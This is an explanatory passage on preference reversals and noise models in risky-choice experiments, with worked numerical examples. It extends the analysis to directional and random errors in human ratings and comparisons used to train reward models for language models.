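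Loomes and Pogrebna's data allow such a check on choice errors. In their second experiment, 184 people faced the same choice between a P-bet and a $-bet eight times, spread among many other questions. Of these, 144 gave the same answer every time. At the 46% error rate that Braga's fit requires, we would expect fewer than two people to do so. Counting every answer that went against a person's own majority as an error gives a rate of only about 5.5%. The bets and participants were not those of 1971, but the difference between the two error rates is very large.

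In *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, Schmidt and Hey (2004) studied reversals by presenting participants with the same risky options on five occasions. Participants made choices on three occasions and stated selling and buying prices on the other two. Using an extended error model, Schmidt and Hey classified a considerable fraction of the reversals as pricing errors and found that choice errors played only a minor role. They also concluded that scale compatibility, the idea that people give too much weight to money amounts when they must answer in money, could not be the sole explanation of reversals.

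Schmidt and Hey's result attributes most of the error to the prices, whereas the best fit to the 1971 data attributes all of it to the choices. However, pricing errors are not necessarily random. They would support the random-error account if they inflated $-bets and P-bets equally often, but errors that nearly always inflate $-bets are a response-mode effect.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his co-workers have developed true-and-error models, which use repeated answers to test whether random error alone can explain preference reversals. These models allow four true patterns. A person may favour the P-bet in both tasks, favour the $-bet in both, or rank the bets differently when choosing and when pricing, in either direction. Each task also has its own error rate. Two rounds of choices and price orderings produce 16 possible combinations of answers, which leaves ten degrees of freedom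 after estimating the three free pattern shares and two error rates. Under the random-error hypothesis, the two patterns in which the rankings differ have a share of zero. A likelihood-ratio test shows whether removing them makes the fit significantly worse.

The test works because true preference patterns recur more often than patterns produced by random error. In the 400-case example, only about 15 of the 72 people (21%) who showed a standard reversal in the first round would show one again in the second. Someone who truly ranked the bets differently in the two tasks, and made errors at the same rates, would show the reversal 67.5% of the time in every round. *Testing independence conditions in the presence of errors and splitting effects* (Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider, 2017) applies this kind of error correction to independence, a central assumption of expected utility theory.

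Repeating a single task cannot reveal a response-mode effect that is the same every time, so an experimenter has to compare different tasks to find it. *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2009) therefore treats noise and bias as separate problems.

### Changing incentives and preferences

Another approach is to change what people have reason to prefer and see whether their answers change as random error predicts. The economists Grether and Plott (1979) expected real payments and stricter controls to eliminate reversals or at least make them much rarer, yet the reversals persisted. But Berg and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on the overall rate of reversals and too little on the pattern across the four cells.

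The evidence comes from data pooled from earlier replications. In replications where payment did not depend on the bets (4,644 cases), people chose the P-bet 52% of the time but priced it higher only 32% of the time. A majority therefore favoured the P-bet in choice and the $-bet in pricing, and the two-error-rate model did not fit the data. In replications where payment did depend on the bets (3,185 cases), the figures were 41% and 28%. The reversal rate fell only from 41% to 36%, but a majority now favoured the $-bet in each task, and the model fitted the four cells exactly.

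In the account that Berg and colleagues call noisy maximisation, people have stable preferences and try to act on them, but make mistakes. On this view, "preference reversal" is a misnomer. Reversal rates can stay high even when real money is at stake, because the two bets in a pair usually have similar expected values, so many people have no strong preference between them and easily report the wrong one.

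As Braga noted, an exact fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model has three parameters to match three independent proportions. The fit was not guaranteed, since the same three parameters could not fit the unpaid data, but the fitted rates also need to be plausible. For the paid replications, the rates imply that 76% of people prefer the $-bet, and that people misorder prices only 9% of the time but choose the wrong bet 33% of the time. In one of Grether and Plott's paid experiments, with 69 standard reversals and 22 non-standard ones, the fit again requires people to choose wrongly in about a third of cases. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants contradicted their own majority choice far less often.

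Berg and colleagues have better evidence from experiments in which they controlled people's preferences. The bets paid points, which determined a person's chance of winning a prize in a second lottery. By changing the formula that converted points into chances, the experimenters could reward people for avoiding risk, seeking it, or ignoring it. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of 9 points and otherwise 2, and the $-bet offered an 11 in 36 chance of 27 points and otherwise 1. Both bets paid about 9 points on average. Under the risk-averse formula, the P-bet was worth the same as a certain 8.7 points, and the $-bet the same as a certain 4.1. Under the risk-seeking formula, these values were 8.9 and 17.3. The experimenters therefore knew the correct answer in both tasks.

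The table shows the results with payment. The numbers of reversals follow from the rates that Berg and colleagues report.

| Induced attitude to risk | P-bet chosen | P-bet priced higher | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | Fitted p, r, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (275 cases) | 93% | 88% | 29 | 16 | 0.99, 0.07, 0.11 |
| Neutral (244 cases) | 55% | 59% | 40 | 49 | 0.63, 0.30, 0.16 |
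| Seeking (247 cases) | 15% | 32% | 24 | 68 | 0.01, 0.14, 0.32 |

The experimenters knew independently that nearly everyone should prefer the P-bet under the risk-averse formula and the $-bet under the risk-seeking one, and the values of p fitted from the answers alone agree with this. The imbalance between standard and non-standard reversals also changes direction between the two groups. Because s is larger than r in both, the formula (2p − 1)(s − r) predicts more standard reversals when people prefer the P-bet and more non-standard ones when they prefer the $-bet. A fixed tendency to overprice $-bets would have produced mostly standard reversals in the risk-seeking group too, but non-standard ones outnumbered them there by almost three to one.

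The prices fit the random-error account less well, because their errors do not average to zero. People in the risk-averse groups priced the bets above their correct values by an average of 2.1 points with high payments, 3.5 with low payments and 4.1 with none. Those in the risk-seeking groups priced them too low, by 2.0, 2.0 and 4.0 points. One interpretation is that people only partly adopted the attitude to risk that the formula was meant to induce, and that prices showed this more than choices did. People in the risk-averse groups would then overprice the $-bet and those in the risk-seeking groups would underprice it, which would also explain why the imbalance changes direction. The two-error-rate model cannot distinguish this from random error, because it uses only the order of the two prices, not their size.

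In further experiments, Berg and colleagues separated the effect of payment from the effect of playing the bets. When participants neither played the bets nor were paid, there were 46 standard reversals and 9 non-standard ones in 134 cases, and the model did not fit the data. When other participants played the bets without being paid, there were 35 and 20 in 141 cases, and the model's misfit was not significant. Berg and colleagues suggest that playing lets people keep score, which gives the outcomes some value. However, the samples are small, and failing to reject a model with no spare degrees of freedom is weak support for it.

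Paying participants does not always make their answers look like random error. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, which used real money, most participants still chose one bet while most gave the other a higher value. The same happened in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, where people had money at stake in both tasks. Of the 184 participants, 144 chose the P-bet more often than the $-bet, but only 25 gave it the higher value.

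### Inferring values from choices

Someone who chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the $-bet higher may have priced both bets accurately and have circular preferences. For example, they might prefer the $-bet to £8, £8 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. To check for this, an experimenter can work out the value of each bet from choices alone and see whether the reversals remain.

Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the value of each bet by having people choose repeatedly between the bet and a range of certain sums. Because a person may accept £8 instead of a bet one day and refuse it the next, they looked for the sum at which the person would choose the bet half of the time. In their first experiment, 101 people considered a $-bet with a 30% chance of £40 and a P-bet with a 70% chance of £15. They chose between each bet and every whole number of pounds from £4 to £12, four times each,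 making 36 choices per bet. The estimated value was £3.50 plus 25p for every time the person chose the bet, so it was £7.50 for someone who chose the bet 16 times.

Each participant also chose directly between the two bets eight times. A participant reversed if the bet they chose more often had the lower inferred value. Only 10 of the 101 participants reversed, nine in the standard direction and one in the other. Even for these 10, the two inferred values differed by at most £1.50. The 9:1 split is unlikely to be due to chance, so there may be a slight tendency towards circular preferences, but it is far too small to explain the usual rate of reversals.

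Estimating a separate value for each person and bet is important because, if everyone had faced the same certain sum, random choices alone could have made circular answers more common in one direction than in the other. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) proposed a design for measuring health preferences that also separates true circular preferences from those created only by random error.

In their second experiment, Loomes and Pogrebna had people value each bet directly on four occasions, in addition to making the choices. The $-bet now offered a 25% chance of £50 and the P-bet an 80% chance of £12. The researchers made the valuation task as similar to choosing as they could, so it didn't mention buying, selling or prices. People moved a slider, which always started at zero, until they preferred the bet to the lower of two sums 10p apart but preferred the higher sum to the bet. The payment rule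 rewarded them for stating the value accurately.

| Source of the values | $-bet, average | P-bet, average | People valuing the $-bet higher | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | £6.55 | £8.18 | 46 of 184 | 12 | 1 |
| Stated directly | £18.32 | £8.87 | 156 of 184 | 117 | 1 |

The stated averages use the median of each person's four answers, which should remove much of the random error. Of the 117 people with a standard reversal, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times. Of those 102, 85 did so even though they valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most that the P-bet could pay.

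People's stated values varied more for the $-bet, where the standard deviation of a person's four answers averaged £4.32, compared with 88p for the P-bet. But if the $-bet answers were scattered evenly around the value implied by each person's choices, about half of the 184 people would have stated a median below that value. Only 10 did, and the average gap between the median and the implied value was £11.77.

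The average gap for the P-bet was 69p, also upwards. A well-known 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed reversals mainly to overpricing of $-bets, partly to underpricing of P-bets, and in perhaps 5% to 10% of cases to circular preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna agree about the $-bets but found that people overvalued all five bets they tested. For a bet with an 80% chance of £40, stated values averaged £29.02, while another group's choices implied a value of £25.12.

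The difference may come from the methods. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, Tversky and his co-authors told participants that they might get to play whichever bet in a pair they had priced higher. This gave participants a reason to rank the bets correctly but not to price them accurately, so it is risky to conclude from their prices that a bet was over- or undervalued. Participants in the 1990 study also answered each choice question only once, and the small set of guaranteed sums used could miss circular preferences in people whose values lay elsewhere.

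One weakness of inferring values from choices is that people may notice what the questions are for. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1990 study in which Bostic and colleagues adjusted the certain sum after each answer. Reversals became rarer, but standard reversals still predominated for two of the four pairs. Bostic and colleagues suspected that participants had realised what the questions were for and started to think in terms of prices. To hide the procedure in a second experiment, the researchers inserted unrelated questions between the steps. The imbalance shrank further, though this experiment had only 21 participants.

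In these results, "overvalued" means valued more highly than choices imply. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as the reference point because most theories of decision-making start from comparisons between two options, but they take no position on which answers reveal true preferences.

People who stated a much higher value for the $-bet than for the P-bet in one pair did the same in the other pair, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two gaps. But the correlation between the stated gap and the gap inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.005. Stated values can therefore be highly repeatable without predicting whose choices favour the $-bet most.

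## How random error can produce a one-sided pattern

Most of the tests above assume that pricing errors have a fixed chance of putting two bets in the wrong order, whichever bet the person prefers. But the prices people give are bounded. Nobody who understands a bet with a top prize of £8 will price it above £8, whereas a top prize of £32 leaves much more room for errors upwards than downwards. Noise on a bounded scale may not average to zero, and the same is true of noise that passes through a curved function before it becomes an answer. Standard reversals might therefore be common even if nobody tends to overprice large prizes.

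### Prices named at random

Braga considers an extreme case in which a person who loses concentration names a price for a bet at random, with every sum between zero and the bet's prize equally likely. The P-bet offers a 97% chance of £8, and the $-bet offers a 31% chance of £32.

If both prices are random, the price of the $-bet is above £8 with probability 24/32, or 0.75, and is then always the higher one. Otherwise both prices are spread evenly between zero and £8, and the $-bet's price is higher half the time, which adds 0.125 for a total of 0.875. If every price were random, people who prefer the P-bet would therefore price the bets in the wrong order 87.5% of the time, and people who prefer the $-bet would do so only 12.5% of the time.

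Occasional lapses also have one-sided effects. Suppose the preferred bet is worth £7.50 and the other £7.00, and one price in five is random while the rest are accurate.

| Random prices | Probability | Wrong order if the person prefers the P-bet | Wrong order if the person prefers the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.04 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Only the $-bet's | 0.16 | 0.766 | 0.219 |
| Only the P-bet's | 0.16 | 0.875 | 0.063 |
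| Overall error rate | | 0.30 | 0.05 |

If people also choose at random one time in five, they choose the bet they don't prefer 10% of the time. With 60% of people preferring the P-bet, 20% of cases would be standard reversals and 6% non-standard. Overall, 58% would choose the P-bet, but 56% would price the $-bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic's model of random error rules out these opposing majorities, but only because it assumes the same rate of pricing errors whichever bet the person prefers.

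These lapses would also mislead a reward learner. A random price averages £4 for the P-bet and £16 for the $-bet. For someone who values the bets at £7.50 and £7.00, the average stated prices are £6.80 and £8.80. Least squares would estimate that the P-bet is worth £2.00 less than the $-bet to this person, who actually values it at 50p more.

People who lapse may well choose between two options at random, but Braga considers it extreme to suppose that they would name prices anywhere between zero and the prize. He expects most pricing errors to be smaller and more evenly spread around the true value, which would also reduce the imbalance.

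### Preferences that vary between answers

In Braga's main model, people make no errors, but their preferences fluctuate. Each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision. When choosing between two bets, a person uses one draw for both, but when pricing them, the person uses a separate draw for each.

Suppose that in one mood a person values the P-bet at £4 and the $-bet at £3, and in another, equally common mood, at £2 and £1. They choose the P-bet every time. But if they price the P-bet in the second mood and the $-bet in the first, they give the $-bet the higher price. This happens a quarter of the time and produces a standard reversal, while non-standard reversals never occur. The prices still average £3 and £2, so least squares recovers the right difference. The inferred reward can therefore be right even when all the reversals go in one direction.

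If the person chooses the P-bet with probability g and prices it higher with probability h, the model allows any h between

g²/2 and 1 − (1 − g)²/2

Someone who chooses the P-bet half the time could thus price it above the $-bet as little as 12.5% of the time. This would require them, on half of all occasions, to value the P-bet at nothing and the $-bet at more than the P-bet's prize. On the other half, the P-bet's value would have to be equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its prize, with the $-bet always worth slightly less. Braga calls the shape of such a distribution bizarre.

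He also simulated preferences that he expected readers to find reasonable, with attitudes to risk varying around a typical value in roughly a bell curve. With the bets from the best-known experiments, g and h differed by less than 10 percentage points whenever g was below 75%. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the gap was 39 points.

With almost no restriction on preferences, Braga's tests do not reject the model on any of five well-known data sets, including that one. They reject it on all five at the 10% level if it assumes that people price the P-bet higher at least 0.67 times as often as they choose it. His simulations imply a ratio above 0.8 for a person who chooses the P-bet half the time. He concludes that there is no evidence so far that fluctuating preferences explain preference reversal, but adds that a firm answer would need an accepted theory of which distributions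 are reasonable.

The model also undermines a common measure, which compares standard reversals as a share of P-bet choices with non-standard reversals as a share of $-bet choices. If everyone has the same g and h, these shares are 1 − h and h. With h at 20%, they are 80% and 20%, however often people choose each bet. Grether and Plott found that the first share rose sharply when they paid participants, and concluded that payment had made reversals stronger, although standard reversals had fallen slightly as a share of all cases.

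### Noise that depends on the options

*Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* (Blavatskyy, 2008) derives one-sided reversals from a less arbitrary kind of noise. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes Blavatskyy's model in detail and tests it.

The model starts from the best lottery that is no better than either option in any respect, which serves as a common floor. If a and b are the amounts by which the expected utilities of options A and B exceed that of the floor, then

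P(A over B) = φ(a) / [φ(a) + φ(b)]

where φ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. An option that is worse in every respect is itself the floor, so people never choose it.

A person prices a bet as if comparing it with every possible sum of money. The probability that they state a price of x or less equals the probability that they would choose x over the bet. Each bet's price is a separate random draw from that bet's distribution.

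In the simplest version, utility is the amount in dollars and φ(a) = a. Take a bet with a chance p of winning y and otherwise nothing. The floor it shares with a sure sum x is a chance p of winning x. The sure sum exceeds the floor by (1 − p)x, and the bet exceeds it by p(y − x), so

P(price ≤ x) = (1 − p)x / [(1 − p)x + p(y − x)]

This equals one half when x = py, so the median price is the bet's expected value. The average price can differ from the expected value, as three bets with an expected value of $8 show.

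| Bet | Median price | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $10 | $8.00 | $7.17 |
| 50% chance of $16 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 20% chance of $40 | $8.00 | $11.31 |

Random error can raise the price of the first bet at most $2 above $8 but can lower it by up to $8. It can raise the price of the third bet by up to $32. This person picks each bet half the time when choosing between the two, but prices the third higher 55% of the time. Standard reversals therefore make up 27.5% of cases and non-standard ones 22.5%. In 21% of cases, the person chooses the first bet and prices the third above $10, the most the first could pay. Researchers call this a strong reversal, and Blavatskyy counts it among the patterns his model can explain.

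### Answering in money or in probabilities

How much room an answer leaves for error depends on its units. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, measured how unsure people were of their choices and valuations. They examined whether this imprecision could explain reversals in two opposite directions, one apparently not reported before, and their model predicts both.

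We can see why from a P-bet with a 70% chance of $12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of $40. Sensible money prices can go up to $12 for the P-bet and $40 for the $-bet, so imprecision can inflate the $-bet's price more. If people must instead say what chance of winning $80 would be as good as each bet, sensible answers can go up to 70% for the P-bet but only 25% for the $-bet, because any higher chance would be clearly better than the bet itself. Imprecision can then inflate the answer for the P-bet more. According to figures that Collins and James reproduce, Butler and Loomes found 50.2% standard and 0.75% non-standard reversals when people answered in money, and 5.2% and 18.0% when they answered in probabilities.

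This does not show whether noise is the cause, because scale compatibility also predicts that people will favour the $-bet when they answer in money and the P-bet when they answer in probabilities.

Collins and James therefore looked at the size of the effect. Each of their 60 participants made 90 decisions, one of which counted for payment. For each person, the researchers fitted a single risk attitude and a single noise level to the money prices, choices and one type of probability answer. They then compared the fitted model's reversal rates with the observed ones.

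| Answer | Standard reversals, observed | Standard reversals, model | Non-standard reversals, observed | Non-standard reversals, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money price | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| Chance of $80 as good as the bet | 15.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

The model fails badly for money prices. The match in the second row is more impressive because the model was not fitted to those answers, but it hides errors for individual pairs. For the pair with the largest prizes, the model predicted 15% non-standard reversals, but participants produced 35%.

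In the other probability task, participants received cash and stated what chance of winning $12 or $40 they would trade it for. They later chose between bets based on their answers. Reversals occurred in 27% of cases, down from 48% with money prices. The model predicted 33%. Collins and James conclude that preference reversals have two causes. Switching from money to probabilities removes many reversals, and noise of Blavatskyy's kind can account for the rest.

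The task with cash produced fewer reversals than the pricing task, but not better answers. People usually contradicted themselves more often in it, for instance by valuing a bet above another with the same prize and a higher chance of winning. Two response modes can agree because they lead to similar mistakes.

The researchers also fitted the model separately to money prices, probability answers and choices. People whose answers were noisier in one task tended to be noisier in the others, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.64. Attitudes to risk showed no such consistency. Their correlations were between −0.16 and −0.03, so a person who seemed cautious when pricing was no more likely than anyone else to seem cautious when choosing.

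In reward learning, a developer who calibrates a noise level in one response mode may be able to reuse it in another, but the preferences inferred alongside it may not transfer.

### Noise in preferences and noise in choices

Learners that use only choices face a related problem. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) combines two kinds of symmetric noise. A person's attitude to risk varies between occasions, and they make mistakes when acting on it.

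In their numerical example, someone chooses between a 50% chance of $10 and a sure $5. The utility of a sum x is x^α, so a person is risk-averse if α is below 1 and risk-seeking if it is above 1. The probability of choosing the gamble is the logistic function of the utility difference, 0.5 × 10^α − 5^α.

| α on this occasion | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Probability of choosing the gamble |
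|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1.4 | +3.04 | 95% |

If α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, around a typical value of 0.9, the person prefers the sure $5 on 60% of occasions. But this preference is always weak, so they often choose the gamble by mistake. Their preference for the gamble is sometimes strong, and then they rarely choose the sure sum by mistake. Averaged over all values of α, they choose the gamble 52% of the time (Bhatia and Loomes give 53%), so a mildly cautious person looks slightly risk-seeking.

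If α varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the person is on average an expected-value maximiser and should be indifferent between the two options, but they choose the gamble 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model converts that rate into a reward difference of 0.34 in favour of the gamble. The true difference is debatable, but the fitted value matches neither the difference at the typical α, which is zero, nor the average utility difference over all occasions, which is 0.62.

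The direction of the error depends on the questions. Bhatia and Loomes simulated choices over many pairs of gambles and fitted a model with no variation in α. Under that model, expected-value maximisers and some risk-seekers looked risk-averse, while highly risk-averse people looked less risk-averse than they were. In a similar simulation, people who treated probabilities accurately seemed to overweight small ones, which would make them appear too fond of long shots. A model that allowed for both kinds of noise recovered the true values closely.

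Comparisons between groups can go wrong for the same reason. Someone who takes the gamble 53% of the time may be more cautious than someone who takes it 47% of the time, if the first person's attitude to risk varies more.

### What a reward learner would need to change

A symmetric error added to a true value is the wrong model under either account. If pricing raises the $-bet directly, the model omits a directional part of the error. If the noise is skewed, the average answer still differs from the value at the centre of the noise, and least squares converges to the average. In the example with an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40, the learner would estimate the second bet's value as $4.14 higher than the first's, although the person values both at $8 and has no bias towards large prizes.

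Ratings can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rater using a slider from 0 to 5 thinks one reply is worth 4.6, but her judgement is off by one point, too high or too low equally often. Since the slider stops at 5, her ratings are 5 and 3.6, which average 4.3. Another reply, which she judges without error to be worth 4.4, gets a higher average rating. A model that allows for the ceiling can correct this only if it also allows the first reply's ratings to be noisier than the second's.

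The two accounts call for different repairs. If skewed noise is the cause, the developer should model how the noise depends on the options and the scale. A fixed correction for $-bets would be too crude because the gap depends on how noisy the person is. If φ squares the advantages instead of leaving them unchanged, the person's answers become less random and the gap in average prices falls from $4.14 to $1.57. Subtracting $4.14 from this person's price for the $-bet would put it $2.57 too low relative to the P-bet.

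If pricing itself shifts values, the developer needs an explicit term for the response mode, because a skewed noise model would not remove the shift. For example, if pricing raised the whole distribution of prices for the $-bet by $4, the higher median would count as evidence under Blavatskyy's model that the person values the bet more.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

Medians are more informative than averages here. In Blavatskyy's model, the median price is by construction the sum at which the person would choose the bet half of the time, whatever their attitude to risk and whatever the value of φ. Braga's occasional lapses would also leave the median close to the true value, since most answers are accurate. Median stated values should therefore be close to the values that choices imply under both kinds of noise, and a systematic disparity is hard to attribute to either kind.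 Loomes and Pogrebna studied this disparity and found that answers were highly regular within each type of task, but that choosing and valuing appeared to evoke very different cognitive processes.

If skewed noise inflates the values people give $-bets, people who answer more erratically should inflate them more and show more reversals. Collins and James found no such link with money prices. The number of reversals had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the number of times a person priced a bet above a better one, and of 0.00 with failures to give an obvious answer, such as pricing a certain $12 at $12. The counts were small, so the study could have missed a weak link.

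Braga and Starmer ran an experiment that varied the task but kept money as the unit. People offered to sell bets in repeated auctions, and Braga analysed the fifth price each person gave. One group's auctions paid the second-lowest asking price, and the other's paid the second-highest. In theory, the best strategy in both is to ask for what the bet is worth to you. The first group produced 16 standard and 15 non-standard reversals in 87 cases, and the second produced 30 standard and 7 non-standard in 86. Participants were randomly assigned to the auctions, so a fixed spread of preferences cannot explain the difference. The task must have affected the prices, though this experiment does not show how.

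The evidence therefore favours a directional effect of pricing, with skewed noise as a contributor. It counts only against particular noise models, and someone could propose another. Bhatia and Loomes acknowledge that researchers cannot yet identify the right kind of noise from data alone. But a noise model that reproduced the results of Loomes and Pogrebna would have to centre stated prices for the $-bet above the sum at which people are indifferent, which would itself be a response-mode effect.

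## Directional errors in human ratings of language-model outputs

The evidence for a directional effect so far comes from bets, whose prizes and probabilities an experimenter can vary. A language model's replies have no comparable features to vary, and nobody knows their true value. Annotation data can still address three narrower questions: whether annotators contradict themselves, whether the contradictions tend to go in one direction, and whether ratings and comparisons of the same replies disagree in a predictable direction. Purely random error would also make annotators contradict themselves, so contradictions alone do not establish a directional effect.

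### Whether annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. They looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Since annotators rarely score the same item twice, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

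Both rates include differences that are not contradictions. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the rest, the replies differed, and the person may have liked one more. The PRISM rate is also uncertain. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The average difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report fits that larger pool better. If only a fifth of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by more than 58 points on average to produce it.

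The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was worse. For example, one pair included a question about pupils' personal details and another about how a school records grades. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations came from annotators who scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. In 113 of the 673 observations, or 17%, the gap was more than 15 points and either the prompts were equivalent or the less bad one scored higher.

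The clearest contradictions in PRISM are 44 cases where someone gave identical replies from the same model different scores, which differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot. They based this mainly on whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so the classification is an interpretation and not a measurement of what annotators were thinking. They selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves.

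### Whether the contradictions lean one way

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms allow a simple check, because random differences should cancel when we average over annotators.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Annotators differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Software security testing | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
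| Overriding reactor safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the security prompts, more than a fifth of annotators gave very different scores, but the averages differ by only about a point, which is consistent with random error. The reactor prompts differ by 14.9 points on average, and adding annotators would not remove that gap. The gap may be an effect of wording, but one prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so annotators could reasonably have found the first more worrying.

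Ghafouri and colleagues base their main claim about direction on a different measure. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms prompts to harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme with at least five scored prompts, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of their scores drawn at random

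A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Those below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise.

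That conclusion does not follow from a comparison between annotators. Nobody knows the correct harm scores, so the stricter group may have different values. The ratio also doesn't use repeated questions. An annotator who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 80 gets a higher ratio for that theme than someone with the same overall spread who scores both at 70, even though the first may be more careful.

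The upper limit of the scale can also make strict annotators look consistent. Suppose one annotator scores five mild prompts at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five severe ones at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A second annotator judges every prompt 40 points more severe but cannot go above 100, so gives all five severe ones 100. The second annotator's ratio is 0 for the severe theme and 0.45 for the mild theme, compared with 0.20 for both themes for the first annotator. The mild ratio is higher because the limit has reduced the overall spread of the second annotator's scores. Whether the limit helps explain the correlation therefore depends on how many themes are severe.

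Random error could produce a similar pattern. The top of the scale cuts off upward errors, as with the slider that stops at 5, and someone who scores at random averages about 50. So where careful annotators score well above 50, noisier ones will have lower averages even without a permissive bias.

Removing inconsistent annotators would also change mean ratings less than Ghafouri and colleagues report. The 13.2-point shift they attribute to filtering is the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of annotators. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

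They also report that filtering changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled it by whether most gave a score above 50. The label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Drawing from a random half would change some labels too. If 55 of 100 annotators consider a prompt harmful, about 12% of random groups of 50 will have a majority who do not. Without knowing how many labels a random half would change, we cannot tell how many of the reported changes are due to inconsistency.

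### Whether richer noise models are enough

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that developers could handle such problems with better noise models, for instance by giving each annotator their own error rate. They agree that such models exist but reply that different failures need different remedies. For example, a developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but fix the instructions if annotators misunderstood the task. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that tend in one direction. This is right in principle, although their own evidence for such a tendency is weak. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

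In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a true answer, which may be A, B or a tie. For each annotator, they estimate a table giving the probability of each response for each possible true answer. The algorithm alternates between inferring the true answers from these tables and updating the tables from the inferred answers. An annotator's reliability is their average probability of answering correctly.

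The algorithm can detect an annotator who labels too many pairs as ties or favours option A more than others do, but not a preference for long replies, because A is the longer reply in some pairs and the shorter one in others. If all the annotators share that preference, the algorithm will infer that the longer reply is better and rate everyone as highly reliable.

Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Huang and colleagues compute an agreement score s, which is 1 for unanimous answers and 0 for an even split, and set the weight to

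½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1]

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises. An evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one has a weight of up to 1. A directional effect strong enough to make annotators unanimous could therefore count up to twice as much as an honest disagreement.

### Whether ratings and comparisons disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives early evidence from two response modes. The researchers took 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers scored replies individually from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the paired replies, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers in each mode and checked whether the reply with the higher rating also won the comparison.

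| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both modes, including ties | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, but the comparison has a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings have a winner, but the comparison is a tie | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two response modes disagree on about 60% of pairs, but in three quarters of these disagreements only one mode gives a tie. The modes give opposite winners, the closest equivalent of a preference reversal, in about a seventh of all pairs.

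People also disagree within a single response mode. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the verdict of the other three, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The same scoring gives 40.6 + ½ × (27.5 + 17.5), or 63.1%, for the cross-mode comparison in the table. The two modes therefore agreed about as well as people using the same mode did. A response-mode effect is still possible, because both sides of the cross-mode comparison combine three workers' answers. Combining answers should reduce random error and raise agreement, so a real difference between the modes may be keeping agreement lower than it would otherwise be.

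Bansal and colleagues do not establish a direction either. They write in their abstract that annotators rate denser replies higher but favour accuracy when comparing. But in the example they discuss in detail, the people comparing replies preferred the denser one, while the people rating it marked it down. Length did not matter in either mode. Ratings did not rise with length, and winning and losing replies in the comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

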